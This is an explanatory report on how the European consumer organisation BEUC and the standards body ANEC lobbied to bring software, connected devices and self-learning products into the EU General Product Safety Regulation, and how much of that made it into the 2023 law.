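# BEUC's positions on AI-enabled products in the EU General Product Safety Regulation

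## Why did BEUC think the old product safety law could not handle software and AI?

The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), the European Union's general law on the safety of non-food consumer products, replaced a 2001 directive on 13 December 2024. While EU lawmakers worked on the regulation, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC), a Brussels federation of national consumer groups, urged them to make it cover software, internet-connected devices and products that learn or change after sale. BEUC wrote most of its papers on the subject with ANEC, a small association that represents consumers when European bodies draw up technical standards.

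AI was a minor part of the campaign to reform the directive. In their August 2020 paper on the reform, BEUC and ANEC (2020) gave the most space to dangerous goods on online marketplaces, where six consumer groups had bought 250 products and found that 66% failed EU laws or technical standards. They gave new technology about two pages, which contain their whole account of the problems software and AI would create for the old law.

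### How the old law worked

The General Product Safety Directive (GPSD, Directive 2001/95/EC) of 2001 was based on one rule, the general safety requirement, which allowed producers to place only safe products on the market. A product counted as safe if, in normal or reasonably foreseeable use, it presented no risk, or only the minimum risks compatible with its use and with a high level of protection of health and safety. The directive had no closed list of products or hazards. Its drafters reasoned that the EU could hardly pass a law for every existing or future product, so it needed a broad law to fill the gaps.

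Harmonised products, which have an EU safety law of their own, make up about two thirds of the non-food goods on the EU market, according to Evroux (2023), in *General product safety regulation*, a briefing for the European Parliament. They include toys and electrical appliances. The remaining third, which includes furniture, clothes and most childcare articles, had only the GPSD. The directive also applied to harmonised products where their own law left out a risk, and officials called it a safety net because of this double role. For example, EU car law long had no provisions on recalls, so car recalls fell under the GPSD, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021).

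National market surveillance authorities enforced the rules. They could test samples, ban a product, withdraw it from sale or, as a last resort, recall it from buyers. They warned each other of serious risks through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. In 2019 the EU tightened surveillance, but only for harmonised products. BEUC and ANEC asked why a doll's bed, which is a toy, should get closer checks than a child's bed, which is furniture.

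Replacing the directive took a long time:

- **December 2001:** Parliament and Council adopt the GPSD.
- **2013:** The Commission proposes a replacement. It stalls in the Council over a clause on compulsory "Made in" labels, and the Commission withdraws it in September 2020.
- **30 June 2021:** The Commission proposes the GPSR.
- **28 November 2022:** Parliament and Council reach a political deal.
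- **10 May 2023:** They adopt the regulation, by the date in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)346* (2023).
- **13 December 2024:** The regulation applies. Products already on the market before that day may stay on sale if they meet the old directive, as EU-OSHA's *Directive 2001/95 EC* explains.

### Hacking came before AI

BEUC first worried about connected products. In March 2018, ANEC and BEUC's *Cybersecurity for connected products* (2018) called for the GPSD to include "security for safety", the idea that a product open to attack cannot be safe. In November, BEUC's factsheet *How the EU can make smart products consumer-proof* (2018) presented results from member groups' tests. Ethical hackers working for Test Achats found flaws in nearly half of 19 smart home appliances. They put a malicious app on a children's tablet in under a minute, which let them watch through the camera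 and listen through the microphone. In Britain, the consumer group Which? found at least one security flaw in 8 of 15 appliances.

The tests are decent evidence that manufacturers were careless about security, but they do not document injuries. The factsheet does not mention AI.

BEUC added AI to its argument in the August 2020 paper, after the Commission had discussed many of the same issues. The Commission had published its *Report on the safety and liability implications of Artificial Intelligence* on 19 February 2020, alongside its White Paper on AI. In June, it had also raised the option of extending the definition of a product to standalone software (software supplied by itself, such as an app).

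BEUC and ANEC distinguished between two types of product. A connected product contains software and stays as it was at the factory until someone updates it remotely or hacks it. A self-learning product uses incoming data to refine its own decisions, so it can change without anyone intervening. The two types overlap, and the groups wanted the reform to address both. They also argued that four concepts in the directive no longer worked.

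### "Safety"

The 2018 factsheet claimed that EU law defined safety solely as protection against physical damage. In 2020, BEUC and ANEC instead called the legal definition "quite broad" and said the problem was that people had traditionally read it as being about mechanical, chemical and similar risks to the body. The later account is more accurate, because the directive refers to the "safety and health of persons" and does not limit the causes of harm to mechanical or chemical ones.

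The narrow reading causes problems when somebody hacks a product. BEUC and ANEC gave the hypothetical examples of a third party exploiting a security gap in a connected oven and starting a fire, and a self-driving car losing its connection and crashing. A traditional inspector would recognise the physical harm afterwards but might miss the weakness beforehand, since an oven can have sound wiring and a weak password.

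The third example is a real case, and it is harder to fit into the old reading. In 2019 Iceland's authorities issued an alert about a children's smartwatch, the Enox Safe-KID-One. The watch's app exchanged unencrypted data with a server that anyone could access without logging in. According to BBC's *Children's smartwatch recalled over data fears*, an attacker could locate the child, talk to the child through the watch, or make it call a number of the attacker's choosing. The danger came from strangers who could misuse the watch, rather than from the watch itself. Consumer groups already knew of this risk. BEUC's *Ensuring cybersecure consumer products* (2020) describes Norwegian tests from 2016 and 2017 in which outsiders easily hacked connected toys and watches and spoke directly to children.

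(BEUC and ANEC's footnote gives the wrong number for the alert. A12/1671/15 is a German notice about a car radio whose software gaps could let an intruder into the car's control systems. The watch is A12/0157/19.)

The recall is weaker evidence about the GPSD than BEUC and ANEC's use of it suggests. The European Commission's *Safety Gate* (2019) alert, which survives in a Portuguese copy, lists a breach of the Radio Equipment Directive, the specific law for wireless devices. So an authority was able to recall a product over a security flaw using a harmonised law that BEUC had described months earlier as limited to physical safety. Enox, however, called the decision "excessive", told the BBC that the watch had passed tests by German regulators, and said its distributor had appealed.

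The Commission disagreed with BEUC and ANEC about the existing law. It held that the concept of safety already covered cyber risks and the loss of a connection, and that explicit provisions could add protection and legal certainty. That certainty matters a good deal to a company deciding whether to fight a recall. On either reading, the GPSD covered only risks to people's health or safety, as the Commission's staff explained in 2021. It did not cover the theft of money or data through a hacked device if nobody was in danger.

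### "Product"

The directive's definition of a product is circular. It begins "'product' shall mean any product", then specifies the product's likely users and how it must reach them. It does not mention software, whether built into a device or downloaded later. BEUC and ANEC asked what would happen if an update caused a safety problem, and who would be responsible for a self-learning AI product.

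BEUC and ANEC gave the example of an implanted insulin device that delivers the wrong dose, either because it malfunctions or because bad data leads it to a wrong decision. The example shows how an automated decision can injure someone even when every mechanical part works as designed. They said only that this "could be" the case and cited no incident. The example is an awkward choice for a paper about the GPSD, because the directive did not cover medical devices. Those have their own regulation, which already dealt with standalone software.

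Unlike BEUC and ANEC, the European Commission distinguished between software in a device at the time of sale and standalone software. For the first, it saw little doubt that the producer was responsible for the finished product, including the software, however many suppliers contributed. Harmonised laws mostly had no specific provisions for standalone software, and the Commission thought explicit requirements might be necessary. Read together, the two papers place the gap in software supplied separately from the device, particularly by a different company.

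### "Maintenance"

The definition of a safe product took account of any "maintenance requirements". For a boiler, that means servicing. BEUC and ANEC could not tell whether it also required the producer of a connected device to supply software updates for as long as people used it, or what followed if the producer stopped issuing updates or owners failed to install them. In either case, a security hole discovered after the sale would stay open. Consumentenbond had found that many manufacturers gave low priority to fixing such holes, or even to telling buyers how long they would provide updates.

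Software updates can also cause harm. In December 2015 Nest, a Google-owned company, sent new software to its thermostats. Co-founder Matt Rogers admitted, in remarks that appear in The Register's *Nest thermostat owners out in the cold after software update cockup* (2016), that the update contained a bug that stayed hidden for about two weeks. The bug then drained the batteries and shut the devices down. Engadget's *Software bug forced Nest thermostats offline* (2016) describes a *New York Times* writer waking in a cold house, and owners having to repair their thermostats by hand. The failure involved neither a hacker nor AI. BEUC and ANEC complained that manufacturers alone decide to send such updates, and suggested that the law could restrict changes that make a product less safe.

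The Commission compared an update to maintenance as long as it did not significantly change the product or introduce risks that the original assessment had not foreseen. An update that substantially changed the product might legally make it a new product, which would need a new assessment. This distinction helps to classify updates but does not settle whether a producer owes them to the customer, which was the point BEUC and ANEC had raised.

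### "Placing on the market"

The fourth concept determines when a product has to be safe. BEUC and ANEC read the GPSD as requiring a product to be safe when it first goes on sale, without specifying how far the producer must monitor its behaviour once it runs new software. They suggested replacing the concept with "continued conformity", a duty to keep a product safe throughout its expected life.

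The old law did still apply after a product was sold. Producers had to stay informed about the risks their products might pose, and to tell the authorities at once if they knew, or ought to have known, that a product was dangerous. Authorities could check products "up to the final stage of use or consumption". But these duties mostly began with a sign of danger, so a producer could release a major update and not reassess the product's safety until complaints came in.

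Self-learning products are the hardest case for this arrangement, because they may change without an update that would prompt a new assessment. The Commission also recognised that if a system's behaviour drifts away from what its maker foresaw, the assessment made before sale no longer describes the product. It suggested a new risk assessment when a product changes in important ways during its life.

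The two papers differ on how common it was in 2020 for products to keep learning while in use. BEUC and ANEC wrote that many automated decision systems were self-learning and kept refining their decisions with new data. The Commission noted that "self-learning" mostly referred to learning during training, and that AI systems, especially in healthcare, normally stopped learning before anyone used them. If the Commission was right, products that kept learning in use were mainly a future problem, and ordinary software updates were the pressing one. BEUC and ANEC gave no real example of a consumer product that had become dangerous through self-learning.

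### How much of the diagnosis held up

The Commission's report went further on AI itself than BEUC and ANEC's two pages. It covered faulty training data, systems whose decisions nobody can trace, and the mental strain a humanoid robot might put on an older person. BEUC and ANEC were firmer on the general law and wanted lawmakers to revise its core concepts.

The Commission then moved somewhat closer to their view. In February 2020 it had said that safety already included cyber risks. By June 2021, its staff found it unclear whether the GPSD's definition of safety included those risks, and how far the directive applied to AI, software updates and standalone software, according to Evroux's summary of their impact assessment.

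Industry groups drew a different conclusion from the same uncertainty. Digital Europe, which represents technology companies, wanted lawmakers to use sector-specific laws to close any gaps on AI wherever possible. The Alliance for Internet of Things Innovation warned that provisions written for specific technologies would add nothing and would hold back innovation by making the law less certain. Sector laws could address many of the risks, since most connected products are wireless and so already fall under the Radio Equipment Directive. But they still leave some risks out, as BEUC had complained about that directive in 2018, and the general law covers those risks only if its definitions are broad enough.

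## What did BEUC ask lawmakers to change?

BEUC and ANEC set out their requests in four documents between 2020 and 2022:

- **26 August 2020:** Their paper on reforming the old directive came ten months before the Commission published a draft. They asked for a wider meaning of safety and for continued conformity.
- **15 November 2021:** BEUC and ANEC's *Keeping consumers safe from dangerous products* (2021) was their reply to the Commission's draft. They now also asked lawmakers to apply the draft's safety criteria to everyone, keep a reference to "misuse" and add mental health to the criteria.
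- **7 July 2022:** BEUC and ANEC's *BEUC’s recommendations on the proposed compromise for a GPSR* (2022) was a letter to the attachés, the diplomats who negotiate for national governments in the Council. It contains their plainest demand on software.
- **13 September 2022:** BEUC and ANEC's *A New General Product Safety Regulation* (2022) was advice for the trilogue, the closing negotiation between Parliament, Council and Commission. The groups mostly chose between the institutions' competing texts, article by article. Support for provisions on lost connections and digital modifications was new.

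The last three documents discuss online marketplaces more than any other subject. BEUC and ANEC wanted the law to treat sites such as Amazon and AliExpress as economic operators, businesses with safety duties in the supply chain. The sites would have to offer only safe products and, if nobody else in the chain acted, carry out recalls and compensate buyers. The groups argued that many goods from outside the EU would never reach European consumers without these sites, and that authorities often had nobody in the EU to hold responsible. In 2021 BEUC and ANEC drafted a 17-paragraph article on marketplaces. In July 2022, BEUC's *EU policymakers lack ambition to protect consumers from dangerous products sold online* (2022) criticised national governments for following Parliament in not making marketplaces liable for what third-party vendors sell.

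The 2021 paper has only one sentence on products that change through "interactive learning", and neither of the 2022 documents mentions AI or products that learn.

### Software

In June 2020 the Commission published several options for the reform. Option 1 would keep the directive and rely on guidance and better enforcement. Option 4, the most ambitious, would replace the directive with a regulation, extend the definition of a product to standalone software, and create a single set of market surveillance rules.

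BEUC and ANEC backed Option 4 two months later. By then the Commission had already raised the subject of standalone software, and the groups' detailed recommendations that August do not list it separately. Bitkom, the German digital industry association, favoured Option 1 in its *Position Paper General Product Safety Directive* because it saw no need for a comprehensive revision.

The Commission chose Option 3, a full revision without the merged surveillance rules, because Option 4 might cost businesses more for a similar result. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021) defined a product as "any item, interconnected or not to other items". The Commission said that the proposal clarified how the rules applied to software, but the definition does not contain the word "software". One of the safety criteria covers "non-embedded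 items" that change how another product works, so a safety assessment of a heater would include an app that controls it. It was less clear whether an app with no device attached was itself a product.

BEUC and ANEC did not raise this in their 2021 paper, but France did soon after it took over the chair of the Council in January 2022. The Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise proposal on Block 1* (2022) changed the definition to "any tangible or non-tangible item". France explained in a new recital (an explanatory paragraph at the front of a law) that it made the change because software could pose risks both inside another product and as a "stand-alone" item.

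In their July letter, BEUC and ANEC asked for a definition of "product" that covered physical products, digital products and combinations of the two. They wanted it "unequivocally clarified" that this included both embedded and standalone software. By September they supported the Council's definition, citing its treatment of the terms "placing" and "making available" on the market. They did not repeat the demand on standalone software, so their clearest statement of it is in the annex to the July letter.

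### Hacking and lost connections

In 2020 BEUC and ANEC asked lawmakers to broaden the meaning of "safety" to include cybersecurity wherever it affects safety. Authorities could then issue alerts about smart products with security flaws and take them off the market. The request did not cover flaws that put only money or data at risk.

The Commission largely agreed. Article 7 of its draft included "appropriate cybersecurity features" to protect a product against outside influences, including malicious third parties, among the aspects to consider when assessing the product's safety. DIGITALEUROPE (2022), the technology industry group, wanted to delete this item. It argued that there was no agreed standard for "appropriate" cybersecurity, that it was unclear how importers and distributors could check it, and that the EU was already writing cybersecurity requirements under the Radio Equipment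 Directive.

The two sides also disagreed about "misuse". The Commission's draft required a product to be safe under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of "use or misuse". Misuse usually means that the owner uses a product in a way the manufacturer did not intend, such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. In 2022, BEUC and ANEC gave the word a wider meaning, calling cybercrime "a form of misuse" and arguing that products must also be safe if third parties gain unauthorised access. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to remove the word because it could expose manufacturers to excessive liability.

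France kept the word "misuse" but read it more narrowly. Its draft recital excluded "reckless, malevolent or criminal behaviour" from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which is hard to reconcile with BEUC and ANEC's reading, since hacking is usually a crime. The difference would matter little as long as Article 7 mentioned malicious third parties. But if lawmakers had deleted that item, as DIGITALEUROPE wanted, legal protection against hackers would have depended much more on the meaning of "misuse".

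A product can also become dangerous when its connection fails. Parliament proposed adding this risk to Article 7, while the Council addressed some connectivity issues in a recital. BEUC and ANEC supported Parliament's addition, which would have put the risk in the binding part of the law.

DIGITALEUROPE wanted to narrow the draft's provisions on connected products. Its members accepted that manufacturers should consider how products affect each other, but only if the products were intended to work together. The Commission's draft also covered other reasonably foreseeable combinations, which is a fair concern for a company whose device can connect to thousands of others. However, people connect devices in ways that manufacturers foresee but do not intend, and DIGITALEUROPE's wording would exclude those combinations. BEUC and ANEC did not respond to DIGITALEUROPE's objection.

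### Products that change after sale

For products that change, BEUC and ANEC mainly asked for "continued conformity", a duty on businesses in the supply chain to keep a product safe and secure throughout its life. This would include protecting against dangers from bad updates, missing updates and lost connections. The groups pointed out that two EU laws on consumer contracts already dealt with updates. Those laws cover what a seller owes a buyer, whereas BEUC and ANEC wanted a safety duty.

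BEUC and ANEC made one suggestion specifically about algorithms. They wrote that continued conformity would "encourage" manufacturers of products with algorithmic decision-making to include safeguards that allow a fallback plan, and to keep a high degree of control if something goes wrong. They cited the ethics guidelines of the Commission's expert group on AI. They gave no examples of a fallback, but a smart heating system might return to a fixed temperature if its software malfunctions. They did not propose a separate legal duty, and fallback plans do not appear in the three later documents.

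BEUC also asked for authorities to have the staff, money and technical means to test connected products and algorithms. A duty to keep an algorithm safe is of limited use if inspectors cannot examine it.

In 2021 BEUC and ANEC welcomed a "reference to continued conformity" in the definition of a safe product. The Commission's draft did not use that term, so they probably meant the phrase "including the actual duration of use". This was a modest gain, because the old directive's definition already mentioned duration. A recital, reproduced by EU Monitor, was closer to what they wanted. It said that assessments should consider the need for a product to be safe "over its entire lifespan".

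DIGITALEUROPE wanted to delete the phrase about duration. It argued that a manufacturer can warn people about extended use but cannot control how long they use a product. Neither the phrase nor the recital explicitly required a manufacturer to supply updates, and BEUC and ANEC had complained about this uncertainty in 2020.

The draft's most direct reference to AI was the last item in Article 7, "the evolving, learning and predictive functionalities of a product". Anyone assessing a product would have to consider these functions. The Commission did not specify how to test them or how much change would be too much.

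DIGITALEUROPE asked lawmakers to delete this item too. It argued that AI software embedded in products would need an assessment under the AI Act, which was also a draft at the time, and that a second set of requirements could be inconsistent with the first. It also said "take into account" was too vague unless lawmakers explained what it meant in practice. France left the item unchanged in its January compromise.

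BEUC and ANEC welcomed the Article 7 criteria as a whole, noting that products may now change because of updates and learning. They did not suggest more precise wording for the learning item, so they did not really answer the complaint about vagueness. A manufacturer of a self-learning toy or heater could reasonably have asked what it should do differently.

The draft also dealt with modifications. A business that substantially modified somebody else's product would take on the manufacturer's duties if three conditions were met:

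- The change affected the product's intended functions, type or performance in a way the original risk assessment had not foreseen.
- It altered the nature of the hazard or increased the risk.
- The consumer had not made the change for their own use.

The Council proposed to specify that a substantial modification could be physical or digital. BEUC and ANEC supported this in September 2022, because a digital change can create a new hazard and so may require a new assessment. But the Commission's provision applied to someone "other than the manufacturer". It would not by itself have made manufacturers reassess a product after updating it, and it fits poorly with a product that changes by learning, because no outside business has modified it.

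They also supported a Parliament amendment that came closer to filling this gap. It required manufacturers to keep their technical documentation up to date, and under the Commission's draft that documentation included an analysis of the product's risks.

### Who has to use the safety criteria?

The list in Article 7 applied only where a product did not already benefit from a "presumption of safety". A product gets this presumption if it meets a European standard that the EU has published for the purpose, but only for the risks that the standard covers.

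BEUC and ANEC wanted to delete the condition. They argued that the criteria should bind businesses, legislators, authorities and standards writers for a product's whole life, "from its design to its disposal". They said it would be counterproductive to use such broad criteria only in specific cases, such as when an inspector had doubts about a product already on sale.

The effect on standards was probably the most important part of this request. If a committee wrote a standard for baby monitors that ignored hacking, the standard would not create a presumption that a monitor was safe from hackers, so an authority could still object. But manufacturers would get no guidance on hacking from the standard while designing the product. If the committee had to use the Article 7 criteria, it would need to consider hacking from the start.

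France's compromise removed the condition and moved the presumption of safety to a separate article after the criteria. In September 2022 BEUC and ANEC called the Council's approach "a convincing solution".

### Mental health

In 2021, BEUC and ANEC asked lawmakers to add the mental health risks of connected products to the criteria in Article 7 of the Commission's draft. The draft's recitals already used the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. They gave depression, loss of sleep and developmental risks for children as examples of harm that new technologies might cause.

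DIGITALEUROPE wanted to remove the definition and the reference to mental health. It called the definition controversial and too imprecise for a law. It also argued that a product does not necessarily cause a condition such as depression, which may result from social behaviour or from content that someone views through the product.

Parliament also proposed deleting the definition. BEUC and ANEC opposed this in 2022 because the definition covered "mental health impacts that could stem from new technologies". They did not address the argument about causation or present evidence of such harm. The distinction between a product and its content makes sense for televisions, because the manufacturer usually has little to do with the programmes. It is harder to apply to standalone software such as a chatbot, because the content is much of what the company supplies.

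### Overlap with the AI Act and other laws

DIGITALEUROPE still wanted specific laws to deal with AI and cybersecurity. Technology businesses had expressed the same view in the European Commission's consultation, while consumer groups and several national authorities wanted safety to include cybersecurity. The Commission kept the new criteria so that the general law would cover risks that more specific laws missed, including risks to consumers' health and safety outside the scope of the AI Act.

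The draft limited duplication by keeping the old directive's role as a safety net. DIGITALEUROPE's concern about inconsistency still had some basis, because companies would have to work out which law covered which risk. But deleting the criteria would have made it less clear how the general law applied to AI products outside the AI Act.

BEUC and ANEC thought the draft's safety net was weaker than the old one. They argued that a specific law may aim at safety and still address a particular risk inadequately or not at all. They therefore wanted the general law to apply whenever a risk was "not specifically regulated" elsewhere, and to fill gaps while other laws were being developed or revised. The AI Act was being developed at the time, although they did not mention it. In the trilogue, they supported Parliament's wording on the safety net.

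BEUC and ANEC preferred the Council's position on the precautionary principle, which allows authorities to act against a plausible danger before the science is certain. Parliament wanted to remove the principle from the regulation's scope and limit it to market surveillance. BEUC and ANEC opposed this in the first point of the July letter. France's compromise linked the principle to technological change and "new or emerging risks", which would make it relevant to AI products whose long-term effects are unknown. BEUC and ANEC did not make that connection.

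### Independent testing

In 2020 and again in 2021, BEUC and ANEC asked for lawmakers to be able to require independent testing and certification for some products, such as those that had caused serious accidents and those aimed at vulnerable consumers. They did not name AI or connected products as a category, although a smart toy or a device for older people could have counted as a product aimed at vulnerable consumers.

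In September 2022 BEUC and ANEC complained that all three institutions had ignored the request. They said manufacturers' own certification is often untrustworthy, and argued that a product is not low-risk just because no specific EU law covers it. Highchairs, for example, often appear in Safety Gate alerts. DIGITALEUROPE did not address this request directly. When it objected to a different testing rule, however, it said that manufacturers generally prefer to test their own products so they can use the results to make improvements.

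BEUC and ANEC wanted the regulation to apply within six months of adoption, as the Commission had proposed, and considered a two-year transition too long. DIGITALEUROPE asked for at least three years.

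## How much of what BEUC wanted is in the 2023 regulation?

On 30 March 2023 Parliament approved the trilogue version of the European Commission's proposal without further amendment. The resulting *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the GPSR, contains most of what BEUC and ANEC supported on hacking and lost connections. But it does not state that standalone software is a product or oblige manufacturers to keep supplying updates. Many of its duties on manufacturers also do not apply to harmonised products, which include most connected devices.

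### Definitions and criteria

Article 5 keeps the general safety requirement and extends it from producers to all economic operators.

Article 3 defines a product as "any item, whether or not it is interconnected to other items", that is intended for consumers or that they are likely to use. This includes free products and products that a business supplies as part of a service. The regulation does not cover services themselves, according to recital 17.

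The regulation's definition of a safe product is close to the one in the old directive. It keeps the phrase "including the actual duration of use" from the draft but leaves out the draft's reference to "misuse".

The safety criteria from Article 7 of the draft are now in Article 6. They still cover foreseeable combinations with other products, including combinations the manufacturer did not intend.

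The cybersecurity criterion, Article 6(1)(g), still covers only outside influences that might affect safety. Parliament added "the possible loss of interconnection" to the end of it. Someone assessing a smart smoke alarm would therefore have to consider what it does when the Wi-Fi fails.

Article 6(1)(h) keeps the draft's criterion on evolving, learning and predictive functions without making it more precise. The recitals do not discuss learning, and neither the recitals nor the articles mention AI by name. Like the cybersecurity criterion, this criterion applies only "when required by the nature of the product".

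The GPSR's definition of a product, its Article 6 criteria and its rule on modifications have not changed since 2023. *Regulation (EU) 2024/2748 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) added emergency procedures to the GPSR for goods that the EU designates as crisis-relevant. During an internal market emergency, authorities can presume that such goods are safe if they meet a wider range of standards or national rules. The amendment has applied since 29 May 2026, the date of the current consolidated version.

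### The requests compared with the text

| What BEUC and ANEC wanted | Result | Where in the GPSR |
|---|---|---|
| A clear statement that standalone software is covered | Not adopted | Article 3(1) refers only to an "item" |
| Cybersecurity as part of safety | Adopted | Article 6(1)(g) |
| Lost connections among the criteria | Adopted | Article 6(1)(g) |
| Learning functions among the criteria | Adopted | Article 6(1)(h) |
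| "Misuse" in the definition of a safe product | Not adopted | Article 3(2) |
| Criteria that apply to every safety assessment | Adopted | Article 6(1) |
| Continued conformity | Partly adopted | Article 3(2), recital 23; no duty to supply updates |
| Digital changes as substantial modifications | Adopted | Article 13(3), recital 35* |
| Up-to-date technical documentation | Adopted | Article 9(3)* |
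| Names of embedded software suppliers for authorities | Adopted | Article 15(3)* |
| Encouragement of fallback plans for algorithms | Not adopted | No provision |
| Means for authorities to test algorithms | Partly adopted | Recital 65, on expertise and resources in general |
| Mental health among the criteria | Partly adopted | Recitals 19 and 23 only |
| Precautionary principle in the law's scope | Adopted | Article 2(5) |
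| Safety net for risks "not specifically regulated" | Partly adopted | Article 2(1), recitals 6 and 8 |
| Power to require independent testing | Not adopted | Articles 8(1)(d) and 28 are much narrower |
| Pan-European injury database | Not adopted | Article 20 covers accident reports only |

\* Does not apply to harmonised products.

The loss of the word "misuse" matters little for hacking, because Article 6 still mentions malicious third parties. It could matter more when owners themselves use a product in an unintended way. Authorities then have to show that the use was "reasonably foreseeable", or rely on a criterion about products whose appearance suggests a different use.

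BEUC and ANEC wanted an article on mental health but got a recital. Recital 23 states that assessments should consider the mental health risks of digitally connected products, especially for children and other vulnerable consumers. A recital helps authorities and courts interpret the articles, but it does not create a duty by itself. Recital 19 keeps the World Health Organization's definition of health, but not the draft's examples of harm from new technologies.

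The regulation also keeps the precautionary principle, which Parliament had tried to restrict. Orgalim (2021), which represents European technology manufacturers, had asked lawmakers to leave it out, arguing that it could burden makers of low-risk products without making consumers safer. Article 2(5) requires authorities to take "due account" of the principle when implementing the regulation. BEUC and ANEC had also wanted the recitals to explain its value better, but no recital mentions the principle.

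The regulation does not include the independent testing BEUC requested. Article 8 allows assessors to consider voluntary certification. Article 28 lets the Commission set special conditions for assessing a product, such as sample testing, but only if the product presents a serious risk that requires action at EU level. Neither provision lets the Commission routinely require an outside laboratory to check smart toys before sale.

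BEUC and ANEC had also drafted an article on an injury database. The Commission would have coordinated it, and national authorities would have contributed data on all types of injuries involving consumer products. The groups wanted hospitals to help collect the data, so that evidence of harm could improve product design, standards and laws. Article 20 instead requires manufacturers to report accidents they know about that caused death or serious harm to health. That could miss injuries from software in particular, because someone who hurts their back after following an app's advice may tell a doctor but not the company.

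### Products that change after sale

Article 13 specifies that a substantial modification can be digital, as the Council had proposed. But the rule still does not apply when a manufacturer updates its own product.

Recital 25 is broader in that it does not exclude the manufacturer's own updates. It states that a software update that substantially modifies a product should lead to a new risk assessment if it affects safety. The nearest binding rule is in Article 9, which requires manufacturers to analyse a product's risks before selling it and to keep their technical documentation up to date. That documentation must include a written risk analysis where the product's risks call for one. A company that issues an update with new risks would therefore have to revise the analysis, but Article 9 does not specify that it must do so before releasing the update.

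Manufacturers must also investigate safety complaints and act immediately if they have reason to believe that a product is dangerous. As under the old directive, these duties mostly apply only once there is a sign of danger. They fall short of continued conformity, because a company has no general duty to look for new security holes or to supply updates for as long as people use the product.

Under Article 2, Articles 9 to 18 do not apply to harmonised products, whose manufacturers instead follow the law specific to those products. The new rules on digital modifications and documentation therefore apply to far fewer smart products than their wording suggests. For harmonised products, the GPSR mainly adds the general safety requirement and the Article 6 criteria, and only for risks that the specific law does not cover.

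### Is standalone software a product?

BEUC and ANEC asked lawmakers to state that standalone software was covered. Orgalim asked them to state that it was not. They did neither.

The best textual argument for including it comes from Article 6, which refers to "non-embedded items" that determine or change how a product works. An app that controls a heater fits this description well. If an app is an "item" in Article 6, it can presumably be one in Article 3 too, whose definition does not require a physical object. The regulation is also supposed to fill gaps left by other laws, which favours a broad reading.

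Some of the evidence, however, suggests that the regulation does not cover stand-alone software. The final text lacks France's references to "non-tangible" items and "stand-alone" software. Negotiators may have dropped them because they disagreed, or because they thought "item" was already broad enough. Other provisions seem to be written for physical objects. A recall, for example, is a measure to achieve the "return" of a product, which makes little sense for an app. The recitals on refunds discuss DVDs and USB sticks that carry digital content, but not downloads. Article 15 requires businesses to identify suppliers of software only if it is "embedded into the product".

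The regulation excludes services, so a company that offers an AI chatbot by subscription could argue that it sells a service and not an item. An authority could answer that the app is a product supplied in the course of a service, which Article 3 covers.

The wording fits a downloadable app better than a purely online service, but it does not settle either case. The question matters most for standalone apps, since assessors must consider a device's control app anyway. Commission guidance can help companies, but only the Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation for the whole EU. Lawmakers could also add a clear definition. The Commission must evaluate the regulation by 13 December 2029, taking account of the challenges of new technologies. BEUC and ANEC had wanted an evaluation after three years instead of five.

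### A hypothetical example: the fitness coach

Suppose a company sells a home fitness coach, a screen with a camera and Wi-Fi that monitors people's exercise and recommends what to do next. Some months after launch, the company sends out a flawed update. The coach starts recommending high-impact jumps to people who have reported knee injuries, and one of them tears a ligament.

Different laws would deal with different risks:

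- **Electric shock, overheating and radio emissions:** The EU's laws on electrical and radio equipment cover these.
- **A hacker controlling the camera or the exercise programme:** Cybersecurity rules for radio equipment come first. The GPSR covers any remaining risk to health or safety.
- **Unsafe exercise advice:** This is the likeliest case for the GPSR as a safety net, because the danger comes from what the coach tells people to do and not from its current, heat or radio waves.

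The company could dispute the last point by arguing that radio equipment law also aims to protect users' health and so already covers the risk. BEUC and ANEC had foreseen this kind of argument when they asked for the general law to apply to risks "not specifically regulated" elsewhere. The final text uses the looser phrase "not covered", which makes the company's argument easier to make.

If the GPSR applies to the advice, the company must meet the general safety requirement. An assessment under Article 6 would have to consider the coach's learning functions, its warnings, and vulnerable users such as older people. But the coach is a harmonised product, so the GPSR's duties on risk analysis and documentation do not apply. The company would have to follow the equivalent duties in radio equipment law, which may not require it to analyse exercise advice.

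The update also creates a problem of timing. Any coach that the company sells with the faulty software is a dangerous product, and selling it breaches Article 5. Coaches already in people's homes were safe when the company sold them. An authority could point out that a safe product has to be safe for the "actual duration of use". The company could reply that Article 5 regulates supplying a product, which it had finished doing before the update. But if the update is itself an "item", the company supplied a dangerous product by releasing it. So whether standalone software counts as a product can matter even for a physical device.

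Under Article 20, once the company knew of the accident that tore the ligament, it would have to notify, without undue delay, the authorities in the country where the accident happened. The article covers serious injuries even if they are temporary, and it applies to harmonised products unless the law specific to those products has a rule with the same objective.

An authority would act under the EU's 2019 market surveillance regulation, because the GPSR's chapter on surveillance does not apply to harmonised products. The authority could order the company to correct the software, stop selling the coach or recall it. It could also order an online marketplace to remove listings for the coach, and the marketplace would have two working days to comply.

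In a recall, the company must use any customer data it holds to contact owners directly. Its notice must describe the danger without reassuring words such as "precautionary". Owners can normally choose from at least two of three remedies: a repair, a replacement or a refund. A software fix that owners install themselves counts as a repair if it is easy and safe to install.

If the company sold the coach only as an app, and the app were a product to which no harmonised law applied, the company would have all the duties in Article 9, including the risk analysis and the up-to-date documentation. The GPSR would then place more duties on the maker of an app than on the maker of a device that gives the same advice.

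### BEUC's verdict

On 29 November 2022, the day after the political deal, BEUC said in *EU adequately updates product safety rules for today’s market* (2022) that the new law "ticks many consumer protection boxes". It praised the cybersecurity criterion, the stronger market surveillance rules for all products, and the right to a remedy after a recall. It did not mention AI, products that learn or standalone software.

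Article 6 makes cybersecurity one of several aspects to consider, and only for products whose nature requires it, so the press release's description of it as "a requirement for products to be considered 'safe'" is a little too strong. Still, BEUC had reason to be pleased, as it had been asking for such a rule since 2018.

BEUC mainly criticised how the regulation treats online marketplaces. Under Article 22, marketplaces must process safety notices within three working days, suspend traders who frequently offer products that break the rules, and tell buyers about recalls. Hosting other traders' offers does not make them economic operators, so the general safety requirement does not apply to them in that role. BEUC and ANEC had wanted marketplaces to carry out a recall when the seller fails to act, but the regulation does not require this. Monique Goyens, BEUC's director general, said consumer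 groups "would have liked to see more political will" to hold marketplaces liable for what they sell.

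## What has BEUC argued about AI in consumer products since 2023?

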